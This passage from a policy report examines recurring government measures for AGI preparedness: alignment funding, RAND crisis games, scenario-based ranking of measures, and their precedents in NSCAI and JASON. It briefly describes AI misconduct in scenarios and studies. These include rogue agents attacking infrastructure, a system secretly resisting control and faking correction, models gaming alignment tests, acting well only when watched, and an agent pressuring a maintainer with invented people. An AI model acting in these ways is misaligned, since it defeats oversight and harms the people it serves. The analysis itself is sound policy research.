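Britain's programme funded projects in eight countries, whereas AI Forge accepts only US universities and military academies and requires project leaders to be US citizens or permanent residents. These restrictions may reassure security officials, but they exclude many alignment researchers.

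### Does the research pass the low-regret test?

Alignment and interpretability research has a small direct cost, and much of it would be useful even if AGI never came. Hospitals and banks, for example, also want to know when their AI systems will fail. The benefit against misuse is mixed, because work on resisting attacks should make safeguards harder to bypass, but making a model easier to steer doesn't help when the user is a criminal.

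The more serious worry is that better control methods will lead people to deploy AI sooner and more widely. Both governments hope for this. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page says such research "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said alignment research "tackles this head-on".

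More deployment can cancel out the gain in safety. If research halves serious failures per use, but commanders then use AI three times as often, total serious failures rise by half. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra uses achieve and how bad the failures are.

This objection is weaker if governments deploy AI without waiting for the research, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". If officials are going to use these models anyway, research that halves the failure rate roughly halves the number of failures. Funding the research therefore looks low-regret under current policy, though less so for a cautious government that would otherwise hold back on deployment.

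Rivals can use the results too. AI Forge asks researchers to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so a Chinese laboratory could adopt a better method of control. Everyone would benefit if that prevented an accident, but it could also help the Chinese military field AI sooner. People who worry most about rogue AI will probably accept this trade-off, but those who worry most about losing a race may not.

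### When the system is more capable than its overseers

An AI system that plans convoy routes is fairly easy to check, because an experienced officer can recognise a bad route. But if a system understands logistics, or AI research, much better than any person, people may be unable to check its plans. Military assurance could therefore succeed with convoy planners and teach us little about these more capable systems.

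The British fund is aimed more directly at the second problem. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The military programme, AI Forge, covers some of the same topics, including very capable AI. Its first agenda included the question of how to verify scientific results from systems that surpass human experts. The second, outlined in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, keeps that question and makes controlling AI that does research autonomously a separate challenge.

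However, military needs limit the answers it can reach. DARPA wants containment "without degrading mission effectiveness" and corrections that don't disrupt fast operations. For systems that keep learning during use, the first agenda "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and asks researchers to make such systems secure against enemies. A researcher who feared losing control might conclude that nobody should deploy a system that keeps changing after its tests, but this challenge rules out that conclusion from the start.

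Much of alignment remains unsolved, even for current models. In early December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a misbehaviour test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Some other methods generalised better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the two tasks were quite different.

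The first result supports Cotra's concern that training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests. A supplier's model could likewise pass a military certification test because it has learned to do well on the test. DARPA recognises this general problem and wants tests that change over time and can predict behaviour in real operations. People can compare a convoy planner's test results with what it later does, but if a system is beyond their understanding, they may not be able to tell whether its later behaviour was good.

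### A recommendation with little money behind it

Four of the ten sampled reports recommend alignment and interpretability funding, but five leave it out altogether, more than for any other measure.

Alignment research also tends to get less detail. Fist and colleagues give a budget for CAISI and ask for $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens, but they mention computing subsidies for alignment teams only in brackets and give no separate figure. CAISI's remit doesn't mention alignment research either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the body's new name, lists standards, security and evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary the conservative think tank published shortly after the Action Plan appeared, still listed interpretability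 among the areas that might need more federal involvement.

Fist and colleagues also want CAISI's guidelines to cover how companies should divide their resources between making AI more capable and making it easier to monitor, control and align. This could matter more than grants. If a company with 100,000 GPUs moved 1% of them to alignment research, it would add 1,000 GPUs, about as many as the British fund could rent for 16 months if it spent all its money on computing.

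## Do scenario exercises arrive at these measures?

Exercises and scenario studies published since 2025 provide a rough check on whether people arrive at the six measures without being given a list. Participants often wanted officials who understand AI and can test it. They rarely asked for government compute or security for model weights, and they wanted several things outside the six.

### RAND's crisis games

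In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and play senior American officials at a National Security Council meeting. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

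*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a crisis exercise. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI, and asks for government support.

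Players stressed that Washington must build the capacity to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. This follows closely from the plot, in which officials have to judge a technical claim in each turn, first China's timetable and then the company's announcement. Players also wanted a framework for working with AI companies. They often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and discussed giving the labs sensitive or even classified data.

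The players disagreed about what to do with the knowledge. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act so aggressively that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They could all agree to learn more because doing so didn't commit them to any of these approaches.

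The second crisis produced a similar split. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

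Players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would have preferred a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would have needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly.

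The players also looked for "no-regret options", steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This was a limited test of robustness, because players compared the options across several possible culprits. None of the options is among the six recurring measures.

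Three priorities emerged from the four runs. The first was the capacity to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, which overlaps with the usual recommendations on government talent and evaluation. Players were unsure whether the government should do this work itself or rely on the labs, which employ most of the experts. The other two were more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Neither is on the usual list, though most of the ten sampled reports call for some kind of contingency planning.

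Resilience here means measures such as backup systems for finance, food and health care, as well as communications that a rogue AI can't compromise. Frelinger and Mueller use the word mainly for the AI ecosystem, so they are proposing something different.

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five "playbooks" in all. These include a back channel to China about rogue AI, plans for talking to the public, and ways to counterattack (players' ideas went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons). They don't include government compute, weight security or alignment research, partly because the game begins after the agents have escaped, so it naturally produces more ideas for limiting the damage than for preventing an escape.

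### How notes became findings

RAND analysts, rather than the players, compiled these lists. The analysts had watched the discussions, and they compared notetakers' records of each one to pick out key issues, capabilities and playbooks. They included needs that players only implied. For instance, players kept asking which systems they could shut down, and the analysts inferred that the government needs to know what is deployed and how to work with the companies that run it. This is a sensible way to use a two-hour conversation, but it gives analysts some room to find what they already favour. The published list also omits costs, so readers can't tell what players would have given up to get each item.

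The players may have brought familiar ideas with them too. Of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 went to analysts from RAND or other research organisations and 17 to current or former officials. One group of 12 had only one official. RAND chose the analysts for their familiarity with AI and AI policy, so many of them had probably read reports like the ten in the sample.

Even so, the games are better evidence than lists requested from experts. The Federation of American Scientists asked participants in its forum what "no-regrets" actions the government could take, so they knew the category before they proposed any actions.

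RAND planned a more demanding test, in which later players might start with some of the capabilities that earlier groups had wanted, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If players with a good testing body handled the crisis no better than players without one, that would be evidence against the value of evaluation, which a list of wanted capabilities can't provide. RAND also planned to compare results across different crises.

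### Recommendations drawn from sets of futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND study, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe whole futures instead of single crises. They drafted scenarios from existing writing on AI and geopolitics, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The final eight scenarios combine two paths of AGI development, in which either a single actor leads or several race closely, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development.

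Pavel and colleagues say they offer no specific policy recommendations, but their conclusion names three implications for policymakers. The United States should invest in keeping its lead in AI research, development and talent, build alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, and develop safety and alignment protocols. Pavel and colleagues do not score these steps against the eight futures. They support the first two by pointing to futures that turn out well for the United States, which doesn't show that the steps would help in the other futures.

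In at least one of the other scenarios, the first step, investing to keep America's lead in AI, could do harm. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees America's growing lead as a threat to its own survival and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan, so the investment would help cause the crisis.

The case for alignment is stronger. Pavel and colleagues think that safety and alignment protocols may be necessary whatever happens in geopolitics, and in "The AGI Coup" AI systems take control because their developers' safeguards fail. But in "Authoritarian Advantage", autocrats benefit from AI advisers that are loyal and presumably truthful, which is roughly what successful alignment would give them.

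The Canadian workshop linked its advice to its scenarios more directly. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held the one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition, which gave 30 possible futures. They picked five, favouring extreme ones because these are harder to deal with and people tend to neglect them.

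Each future came with its own policy responses. If AI progress stalls, governments should promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefences. If AI becomes very capable but falls short of AGI, they should manage the disruption and coordinate regulation. The other three futures involve superintelligence, and the main response to each is international cooperation.

The final recommendations follow the same pattern. Arms-control agreements are meant for a contest between superintelligences, and checks and balances for a single actor that controls one. To prevent a rogue superintelligence, the workshop's report recommends that nobody develop AGI until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. It also supports targeted research on making AI controllable, which is one of the measures that recur across reports. But most of the recommendations address one particular danger, and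 they don't cover how each measure would work in the other four futures.

The table compares the six recurring measures with the summary of Two Moonshots and the main findings or recommendations of the other three. "Partly" means the text recommends something close to the measure, or something that would probably require it.

| Measure | Two Moonshots | Robot Insurgency | RAND's eight futures | Canadian workshop |
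|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI talent | partly | partly | no | no |
| Government compute | no | no | no | no |
| Evaluation capacity | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Early access | partly | no | no | partly |
| Weight security | no | no | no | partly |
| Alignment and interpretability research | no | no | partly | yes |

Only three of the 24 cells are clear matches, and two of those are for evaluation. Supporters of the recurring measures can fairly reply that players describe needs, while reports propose ways to meet them. A player who wants the government to analyse a rogue model within days is implicitly asking for computers to run it on. But rented machines or a contract with a lab might meet that need just as well as a government cluster.

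### Britain's scenarios without recommendations

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates scenarios from recommendations. The office prepared its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The 2026 update, written with UK AISI and the science and technology department, adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrites all the scenarios.

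AI progress slows in two of the new futures, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", and continues in two others, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

The scenarios leave out any intervention by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see where those policies fail. The Government Office for Science presents its findings as an aid to interpretation, not as policy prescription. Officials using its guide to stress testing consider what would help or hinder a policy in each future, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. Nobody can cite the scenarios as support for a measure without first testing it against them.

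The recurring measures could be tested the same way. Securing model weights would achieve little in the Open Frontier scenario, where the gap between open and closed models has narrowed significantly. In Take-Off, it would help protect the lead of a partnership between the US government and American companies. That partnership already has extreme power, so the value of weight security would depend on how much one trusted the partnership.

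Evaluation also might not work in every scenario. It would be useful in Slow Burn, where officials would still have to judge which systems were reliable enough to buy. But in Take-Off, the leading system hides its aims so well that attempts to fix it only appear to work, so a good test result might reassure people who ought to be worried. British evaluators would also have only limited access in Take-Off, because the United States restricts what it gives close allies and provides it several months after its own government gets access. Reports that call a measure robust should specify failures like these, but the American reports seldom do.

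### A pilot that ranks capabilities by rule

Mengesha and colleagues come closest to deriving measures from scenarios by a fixed procedure. Their August 2026 pilot uses 28 crises in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing scenarios by preference, they set three either-or questions for each group, such as whether somebody intends the outcome and whether few or many actors have the technology. They looked for a scenario to fit each combination of answers.

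Next, they listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether the crisis creates a need for the capability (A, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no). They rate its effectiveness (E) and its harmful side effects (X), both from 1 to 3. They also judge whether a government could improvise the capability in time and whether anything else could replace it.

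The researchers can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The one they call "no-regret" counts scenarios:

no-regret score = number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

Suppose 20 of the 28 crises create a need for some capability, and it is at least partly effective in 18 of them but has severe side effects in four of those 18. Its score is 14, or half the total number of crises.

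This rule is weaker than its name suggests. A capability can rank first even if it is useless in many scenarios, and a rating of X = 2 still allows significant side effects. The rule also does not measure regret in Savage's sense, so in effect it counts how widely useful a capability is.

The top two capabilities by that count were both forms of coordination: "institutional mobilization", which is roughly getting the responsible bodies to act, and joint action with other countries. They also led under most of the other rules. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest two cheap steps, naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and checking that the government has working contacts with AI labs, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps are closer to contingency planning than to any of the six measures.

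The order changed when the researchers counted only decisive effects, where E = 3. Institutional mobilisation then met that threshold in 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28. Containing AI systems already in use came first with 32%, or about nine. Coordination seems to help a little in most crises but rarely decides the outcome. Some of the six recurring measures may have the same limitation. Expert officials, for example, would be useful in almost any crisis, but they can't stop a rogue system unless somebody has the means and authority to shut it down.

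The pilot also suggests that a short list of robust measures would not always be enough. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far were indispensable, so a government with only the top few would still fail.

However, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, which covers 364 of the 1,820 possible pairs of capability and scenario. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves because they had no expert panel, and they say they treat the ranking as tentative. Rating the other 52 capabilities could easily change it. For now, the pilot demonstrates a method but provides little evidence for or against any particular measure.

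### How a set of scenarios can fix the answer

Even perfect ratings would depend on the choice of scenarios. Of the 15 American emergency-planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism. If the planners had ranked capabilities by the number of scenarios in which each was useful, one that worked only against terrorists would have scored 12, while one that worked only in the remaining scenarios would have scored 3, however likely or destructive those disasters were. If they had instead written three scenarios for each of five kinds of disaster, including terrorism, the counter-terrorism capability would also have scored 3. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

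The AI scenario sets have similar biases. Three of the Canadian workshop's five futures include superintelligence, which helps explain why international cooperation is so prominent in the workshop's advice. RAND deliberately favoured high-impact outcomes over probable ones in its eight futures, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that interviewing mainly AI experts may have tilted the work towards technical questions.

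All 28 of the pilot's scenarios are crises, so its scores can't show how much money a government would waste if no crisis came. When the researchers compared their scenarios with the British set, only about 14% fitted Slow Burn.

A balanced set of scenarios can also become unbalanced when users drop some of them. Britain's health department kept only three of the five official scenarios, those in which AI progress doesn't slow down. It reasoned that the question for the health system was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That assumption may be reasonable, but an action that passes a test against these three scenarios is robust only if AI progress doesn't slow down.

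Sarma and colleagues defend planning for harder scenarios, arguing that experience suggests it often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is convincing for some measures, such as a backup for the power grid, which is useful after a storm as well as a cyberattack. It is much less convincing for weapons against rogue data centres, or for a treaty on superintelligence, which would have little use if AI progress stalled.

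Planning for a severe scenario can also leave a country unprepared for a different one. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would have written different scenarios. They argue that planners should at least declare in advance which dimensions they will vary, so that others can see the bias. It would be better still to have two teams write separate sets and check whether the same measures rank highest in both.

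RAND's planned comparison across crises would be a partial check of this kind. But in both crises described here, AI already is, or seems to be, powerful enough to alarm the president. RAND could add a game in which AGI fails to arrive and the companies that promised it ask the government to rescue them. If players still asked for experts and a testing body, the case for those two measures would be much stronger.

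## Were the same measures proposed before reports spoke of AGI?

Older defence reports nearly provide that test, because their advice to the government on AI did not assume that AGI would arrive soon. The most comprehensive is *The Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt. It appeared in March 2021, almost four years before the earliest of the ten reports framed around AGI.

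Under the coding rule for those ten reports, NSCAI recommended four of the six measures: government AI talent, compute, testing, and funding for interpretability. Only two reports, Rosen and Covino's and IFP's, recommend more. The comparison favors NSCAI because its report had 16 chapters, but expecting AGI was clearly not necessary for recommending most of the measures. Nor was it sufficient, since CNAS stipulated in 2026 that AGI was imminent or already here and recommended none of the six.

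### What the older reports said about AGI

Security writers have discussed AGI for decades. METR's *AGI* quotes a 1997 definition, written in the context of international security, of systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise be needed. Defence reports mostly discussed the idea and set it aside.

In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether the breakthroughs needed for AGI had happened. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answered "Generally speaking, no". JASON saw rapid progress on specific tasks but no sign of a matching revolution in general intelligence, and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest". MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019) said at the start of its study of AI that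 it covered "Narrow AI not General AI".

NSCAI gave AGI slightly more attention. *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the action plan for NSCAI's research chapter, lists eleven priorities for federal funding. The last, "Toward more general AI", covers common sense, learning without supervision and applying knowledge from one task to another. NSCAI wanted the government to help solve these research problems, while the AGI-framed reports are mostly about what to do if somebody solves them.

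### Where each measure first appears

The table gives the earliest clear statement of each measure in a small group of works, mainly by JASON, NSCAI and RAND. Other reports, such as those from CNAS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, may contain earlier versions.

| Measure | Earliest clear statement | Main reason then | Main reasons now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI talent | JASON, 2017 | The Pentagon must know what it is buying | Officials must check companies' claims and respond to AI crises |
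| Government compute | JASON, 2017 | Only large organisations could afford leading research | The state must test models, protect them or build AGI |
| Evaluation capacity | JASON, 2017, and in more detail NSCAI, 2021 | Military AI may fail in unfamiliar conditions | Models may help attackers or escape control |
| Early access | Zelikow and colleagues, 2024 | Officials must know when a model needs extraordinary protection | Defenders need time to prepare, and internal models may be dangerous |
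| Weight security | RAND, 2024 | A thief gets a costly model almost free | The same, and a rival could use the model to automate its research |
| Alignment and interpretability funding | NSCAI, 2021 | Users must be able to tell whether AI works as intended | People must keep control of very capable AI |

The talent measures came from the older reports almost unchanged, and NSCAI had already recommended funding interpretability in 2021. Compute and testing measures also appear in the older reports, but the proposals have changed more than their names. Early access and weight security are new.

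### Talent changed least

NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* warned that agencies relying solely on contractors "will become incapable of understanding the underlying technology" well enough to make good purchases. Four years later, Mitre told senators that officials must "really understand what's happening with the technology". The two arguments are almost the same, although Mitre was worried about AGI and NSCAI mostly about buying software. JASON had made the same point in 2017, saying the Pentagon needed knowledgeable programme officers to be a "smart buyer".

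Some of the remedies have lasted too. NSCAI wanted agencies to borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which the Institute for Law & AI in 2025 considered one of the routes suitable for emergencies. NSCAI also proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The institute's AI reserve corps is recognisably a later version of this idea, but its members would have security clearance in advance and come when a crisis began. This change suits the newer worry about emergencies, which could require help within hours, unlike work such as teaching officials about data.

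NSCAI proposed a US Digital Service Academy, a university modelled on the military academies. Times Higher Education's *Call for new US tech university to feed graduates into government* (2020) dates the proposal to July 2020. According to Federal News Network, students would get their security clearance during a four-year degree and then have to work for the civilian government for five years. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, brought technology officials together in October 2021 to discuss what such an academy would need.

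The academy suits a slow-moving problem. If it had admitted its first students in 2022, they would have graduated in 2026 and joined agencies as junior staff. Someone who expects AGI within two years has little reason to found a university. The institute's 2025 plans are for people who already have the skills.

NSCAI also differed from some newer reports on why experts stay out of government. It thought pay was a smaller obstacle than the belief, often correct, that technologists in government could not do meaningful work with modern tools. That is hard to argue for leading AI researchers, given what frontier companies now pay them, but it may still be true of many other specialists. Raising salaries without providing good computers and models would ignore half of the older advice.

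### Compute split into two proposals

In 2017 JASON recommended that the Pentagon give its own researchers and outside researchers shared access to "large-scale GPU training platforms". NSCAI later backed a similar idea for the whole country, the National AI Research Resource, to close the "compute divide" separating big technology companies and elite universities from most other universities.

The wording has hardly changed since. NSCAI proposed that the resource offer computing, data, "educational tools, and user support". The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) repeated the quoted phrase, and the National Science Foundation now describes the resource as computing, software, data, models, "educational resources and expertise".

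The argument for the resource has also stayed the same. The Atlantic Council still points to the gap between universities and companies, citing a Stanford finding that academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands.

The proposed cost of a national AI research resource rose before the AGI-framed reports appeared. NSCAI suggested starting at $30 million a year. Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) gives the task force's figure as $2.6 billion over six years, which is about $430 million a year, or 14 times as much. The task force published its plan almost two years before Zelikow and colleagues' essay, so the increase can be explained without an expectation of AGI.

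Most of the compute proposals in the AGI-framed reports do not derive from NSCAI's research resource. NSCAI wanted that resource to use commercial cloud services, partly to avoid the "high startup costs of a government-run data center". The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded in October 2021 to continue the Commission's work, now proposes a cluster on a military base under a general. Harris and Harris's one-gigawatt site and IFP's secure facility for weights are also purpose-built, and neither is mainly for universities. Rosen and Covino's proposal, which would buy compute for safety and security researchers, is closest to NSCAI's.

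The role that reports recommend for the state has also grown. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) said that most American AI progress "should remain with the private sector and universities", with more government investment to help. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk. Proposals for research compute predate the reports on AGI, but proposals for government compute to build AGI or guard model weights are new.

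### Testing has a new subject

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* said that AI would need "an entirely new type" of testing, because methods for older military equipment could not show whether it would perform as intended. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) later quoted this passage. NSCAI wanted the Pentagon to test continuously and build new test ranges, and NIST to supply metrics and tools for everyone.

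NIST still has that job and now houses CAISI, so part of the institutional design has survived. But the older reports were mainly about systems the government was going to use. The Pentagon could reject a target-recognition system that confused a bus with a tank. CAISI and UK AISI also test products their governments may never buy, to find out what a criminal could do with them or whether they might act against their developers' wishes. These tests require different experts and usually the cooperation of a company that has little to gain from a bad result.

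JASON anticipated the newer kind of testing when it said that the Pentagon would have to "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior" to find unexpected weaknesses, because checking a system against its requirements was not enough. JASON was thinking of problems such as a convoy of driverless trucks that has to reverse after its leader takes a wrong turn. The advice applies equally to an AI agent that invents people to pressure a software maintainer, although JASON does not seem to have had such behavior in mind.

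### Alignment research has ancestors too

In its request to JASON, the Pentagon mentioned an open letter in which leading researchers had raised concerns about AI. It then asked whether anybody could verify AI agents well enough to "ensure that these systems do what we want them to do", which is close to a definition of alignment. JASON replied that methods for verifying AI were "at present, immature", and that the Pentagon had a considerable opportunity to improve them.

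The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, drafted ethical principles for military AI in 2019. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. One principle was that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

NSCAI then asked for funding for research priorities that include "improved methods to explore, predict, and control individual AI system behavior", interpretability, and interactions between several AI systems. It chose areas that "may not receive significant private-sector investment". DARPA now gives a similar reason for AI Forge, saying that the problems it addresses have no immediate commercial payoff.

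Alignment funding is therefore weaker evidence against inheritance than it seemed in the tally of ten reports, where it appeared to have no precedent in defence policy. The older proposals cover systems that are unreliable, opaque or open to attack, but not the harder problem of systems that understand their work better than their overseers do, or that behave well only when watched.

### Two measures that needed frontier models

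In 2017 the Pentagon had little reason to guard trained models, because it could download public ones. JASON recommended retraining only the top few layers of public image-recognition networks on military pictures. It also described one such network that engineers had shrunk to 470 kilobytes, about one two-millionth the size of a one-terabyte frontier model.

NSCAI's draft introduction still described AI as cheap and widely available. Algorithms were "often accessible", the hardware was "off-the-shelf", and anybody could download the tools for making deepfakes. If dangerous AI is already widely available, securing one company's copy achieves little. NSCAI did devote a chapter to technology protection, but it wanted to protect "ideas, hardware, and companies".

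By January 2025 NSCAI's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had added "large language models and their weights" to an old kind of list, alongside export controls and intellectual-property theft. It wanted rules "balancing open access with national security concerns", much as NSCAI had wanted protection "without unduly hindering innovation and research".

NSCAI did not propose early access. It wanted the government to be a better customer for commercial AI, which usually means buying products that are already on sale. Its closest proposal would have given companies access to government facilities, by letting small technology companies book space in classified buildings. Early access makes sense only when a few companies hold models that could be dangerous on the day of release, and few people in Washington believed that was the case in 2021. Officials also acted before the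 think tanks did. The US testing body signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI four months before Zelikow and colleagues published.

If reports recommend the same measures because they inherited them from earlier work, they should recommend new measures less often. On average, 4.5 of the ten AGI-framed reports recommend each of the four measures with older roots, and 4 recommend each of the two new ones. That difference is very small, and the new measures differ widely from each other, since six reports recommend weight security and two recommend early access. Six measures are far too few for a firm conclusion, but a precedent doesn't seem to make a measure much more likely to be recommended.

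### A standing agenda, or good advice?

Policy experts may already have had a list of measures and attached it to AGI when AGI became the subject people wanted to hear about. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo provides some evidence for this. It says the president needs options for attacking hostile AGI systems because of biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and autonomous propaganda, and its footnote for these threats cites page 43 of NSCAI's report. These threats may be good reasons for concern, but those reasons can't have depended on a belief that AGI was close. The memo also recommends a small team of technology strategists under the vice president, which resembles the White House body for technology competition that NSCAI had proposed.

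However, the memo leaves out much of what NSCAI cared about most. NSCAI called the shortage of talent the greatest obstacle to being ready for AI, and described new testing methods as "a priority task". The memo proposes no testing body and no programme for hiring AI experts. These omissions may mean little, since the memo is only six pages long and one of a series. But an organisation that was simply repeating its old agenda would probably have kept these priorities.

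JASON's study is the best evidence that measures recur because they are robust. JASON thought AGI was remote, while Rosen and Covino wrote after a company had judged its own model too dangerous to release, yet both recommended expert officials and shared compute. This suggests that the two measures are robust to the date of AGI. It does not suggest that they would be worth their cost if AI stopped improving, because both wrote for a government that buys a great deal of technology, and JASON expected AI to be part of most future weapons systems.

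An unchanged proposal fits both readings, so the details that did change are more informative.

The size of the budgets a report proposes doesn't show whether it expected AGI. NSCAI wanted funding for non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and a new technology foundation with a budget of $20 billion. IFP expects much more from AI, yet asks for $84 million a year for CAISI. The money is for different purposes, so IFP's smaller request doesn't contradict its expectations.

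Reports already called for urgent action before they spoke of AGI. NSCAI said that the foundations for using AI throughout the Pentagon had to be in place by 2025. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project said that the next level of AGI would arrive that year, and asked for a six-month steering committee. We would expect deadlines to stay this close if the reports were promoting a standing agenda. The newer reports do want some measures to work faster, such as reservists who can arrive within days.

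The best evidence that the AGI reports did not simply copy earlier proposals is that the designs changed. The reserve corps became a crisis service, some compute proposals moved from the commercial cloud to guarded government sites, and testing moved from the Pentagon's own purchases to other organizations' products. In each case the change follows from the new concern. However, the research resource's design and justification have stayed much the same, so anyone who now defends it as preparation for AGI should explain what AGI adds to the case for it.

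Reusing an old measure is fine if the author shows how its value changes from one future to another. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a RAND paper, openly takes ideas about resilience from civil defence and from preparations for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. It then considers four futures in which AI accidents do increasing amounts of damage. In the mildest, resilience mainly protects profits and competitive positions, while in the worst it may decide whether a company or even a country survives. All four futures assume that AI brings large benefits, so Jackson doesn't test the case in which it disappoints. Still, the paper shows where resilience is supposed to help and by how much, which is harder to see for most of the measures inherited from NSCAI.

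## Do shared funders and staff explain the agreement?

Eight of the ten sampled reports have ties to at least one of two networks. One consists of think tanks and fellowships that receive grants from Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The other centres on Eric Schmidt, who chaired NSCAI, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project and co-wrote two of the ten reports. Critics argue that such ties explain why policymakers in Washington keep getting the same advice, but reports from Open Philanthropy's grantees recommend the six measures no more often than the other reports do.

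### The grants

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, partly through their foundation, Good Ventures. The table lists Open Philanthropy's main recorded grants to organisations that write about AI and national security or train people to work on it. The figures come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with two exceptions. RAND's total for 2023–2024 comes from Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile based on tax filings. The figures for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government, come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

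| Recipient | Amount | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million; $38.9 million | January 2019; August 2021 | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures |
| RAND | $39.3 million in nine grants; $2.5 million | 2023–2024; May 2025 | Grantable; Good Ventures |
| CNAS | $117,000; $5.1 million; $8.3 million | October 2020; July 2022; later | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures; Good Ventures |
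| Institute for Progress (IFP) | $2.2 million; $9.3 million | October 2021; 2023 | Open Philanthropy; Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $2.9 million; $11.8 million | 2022; 2023 | Washington Examiner |
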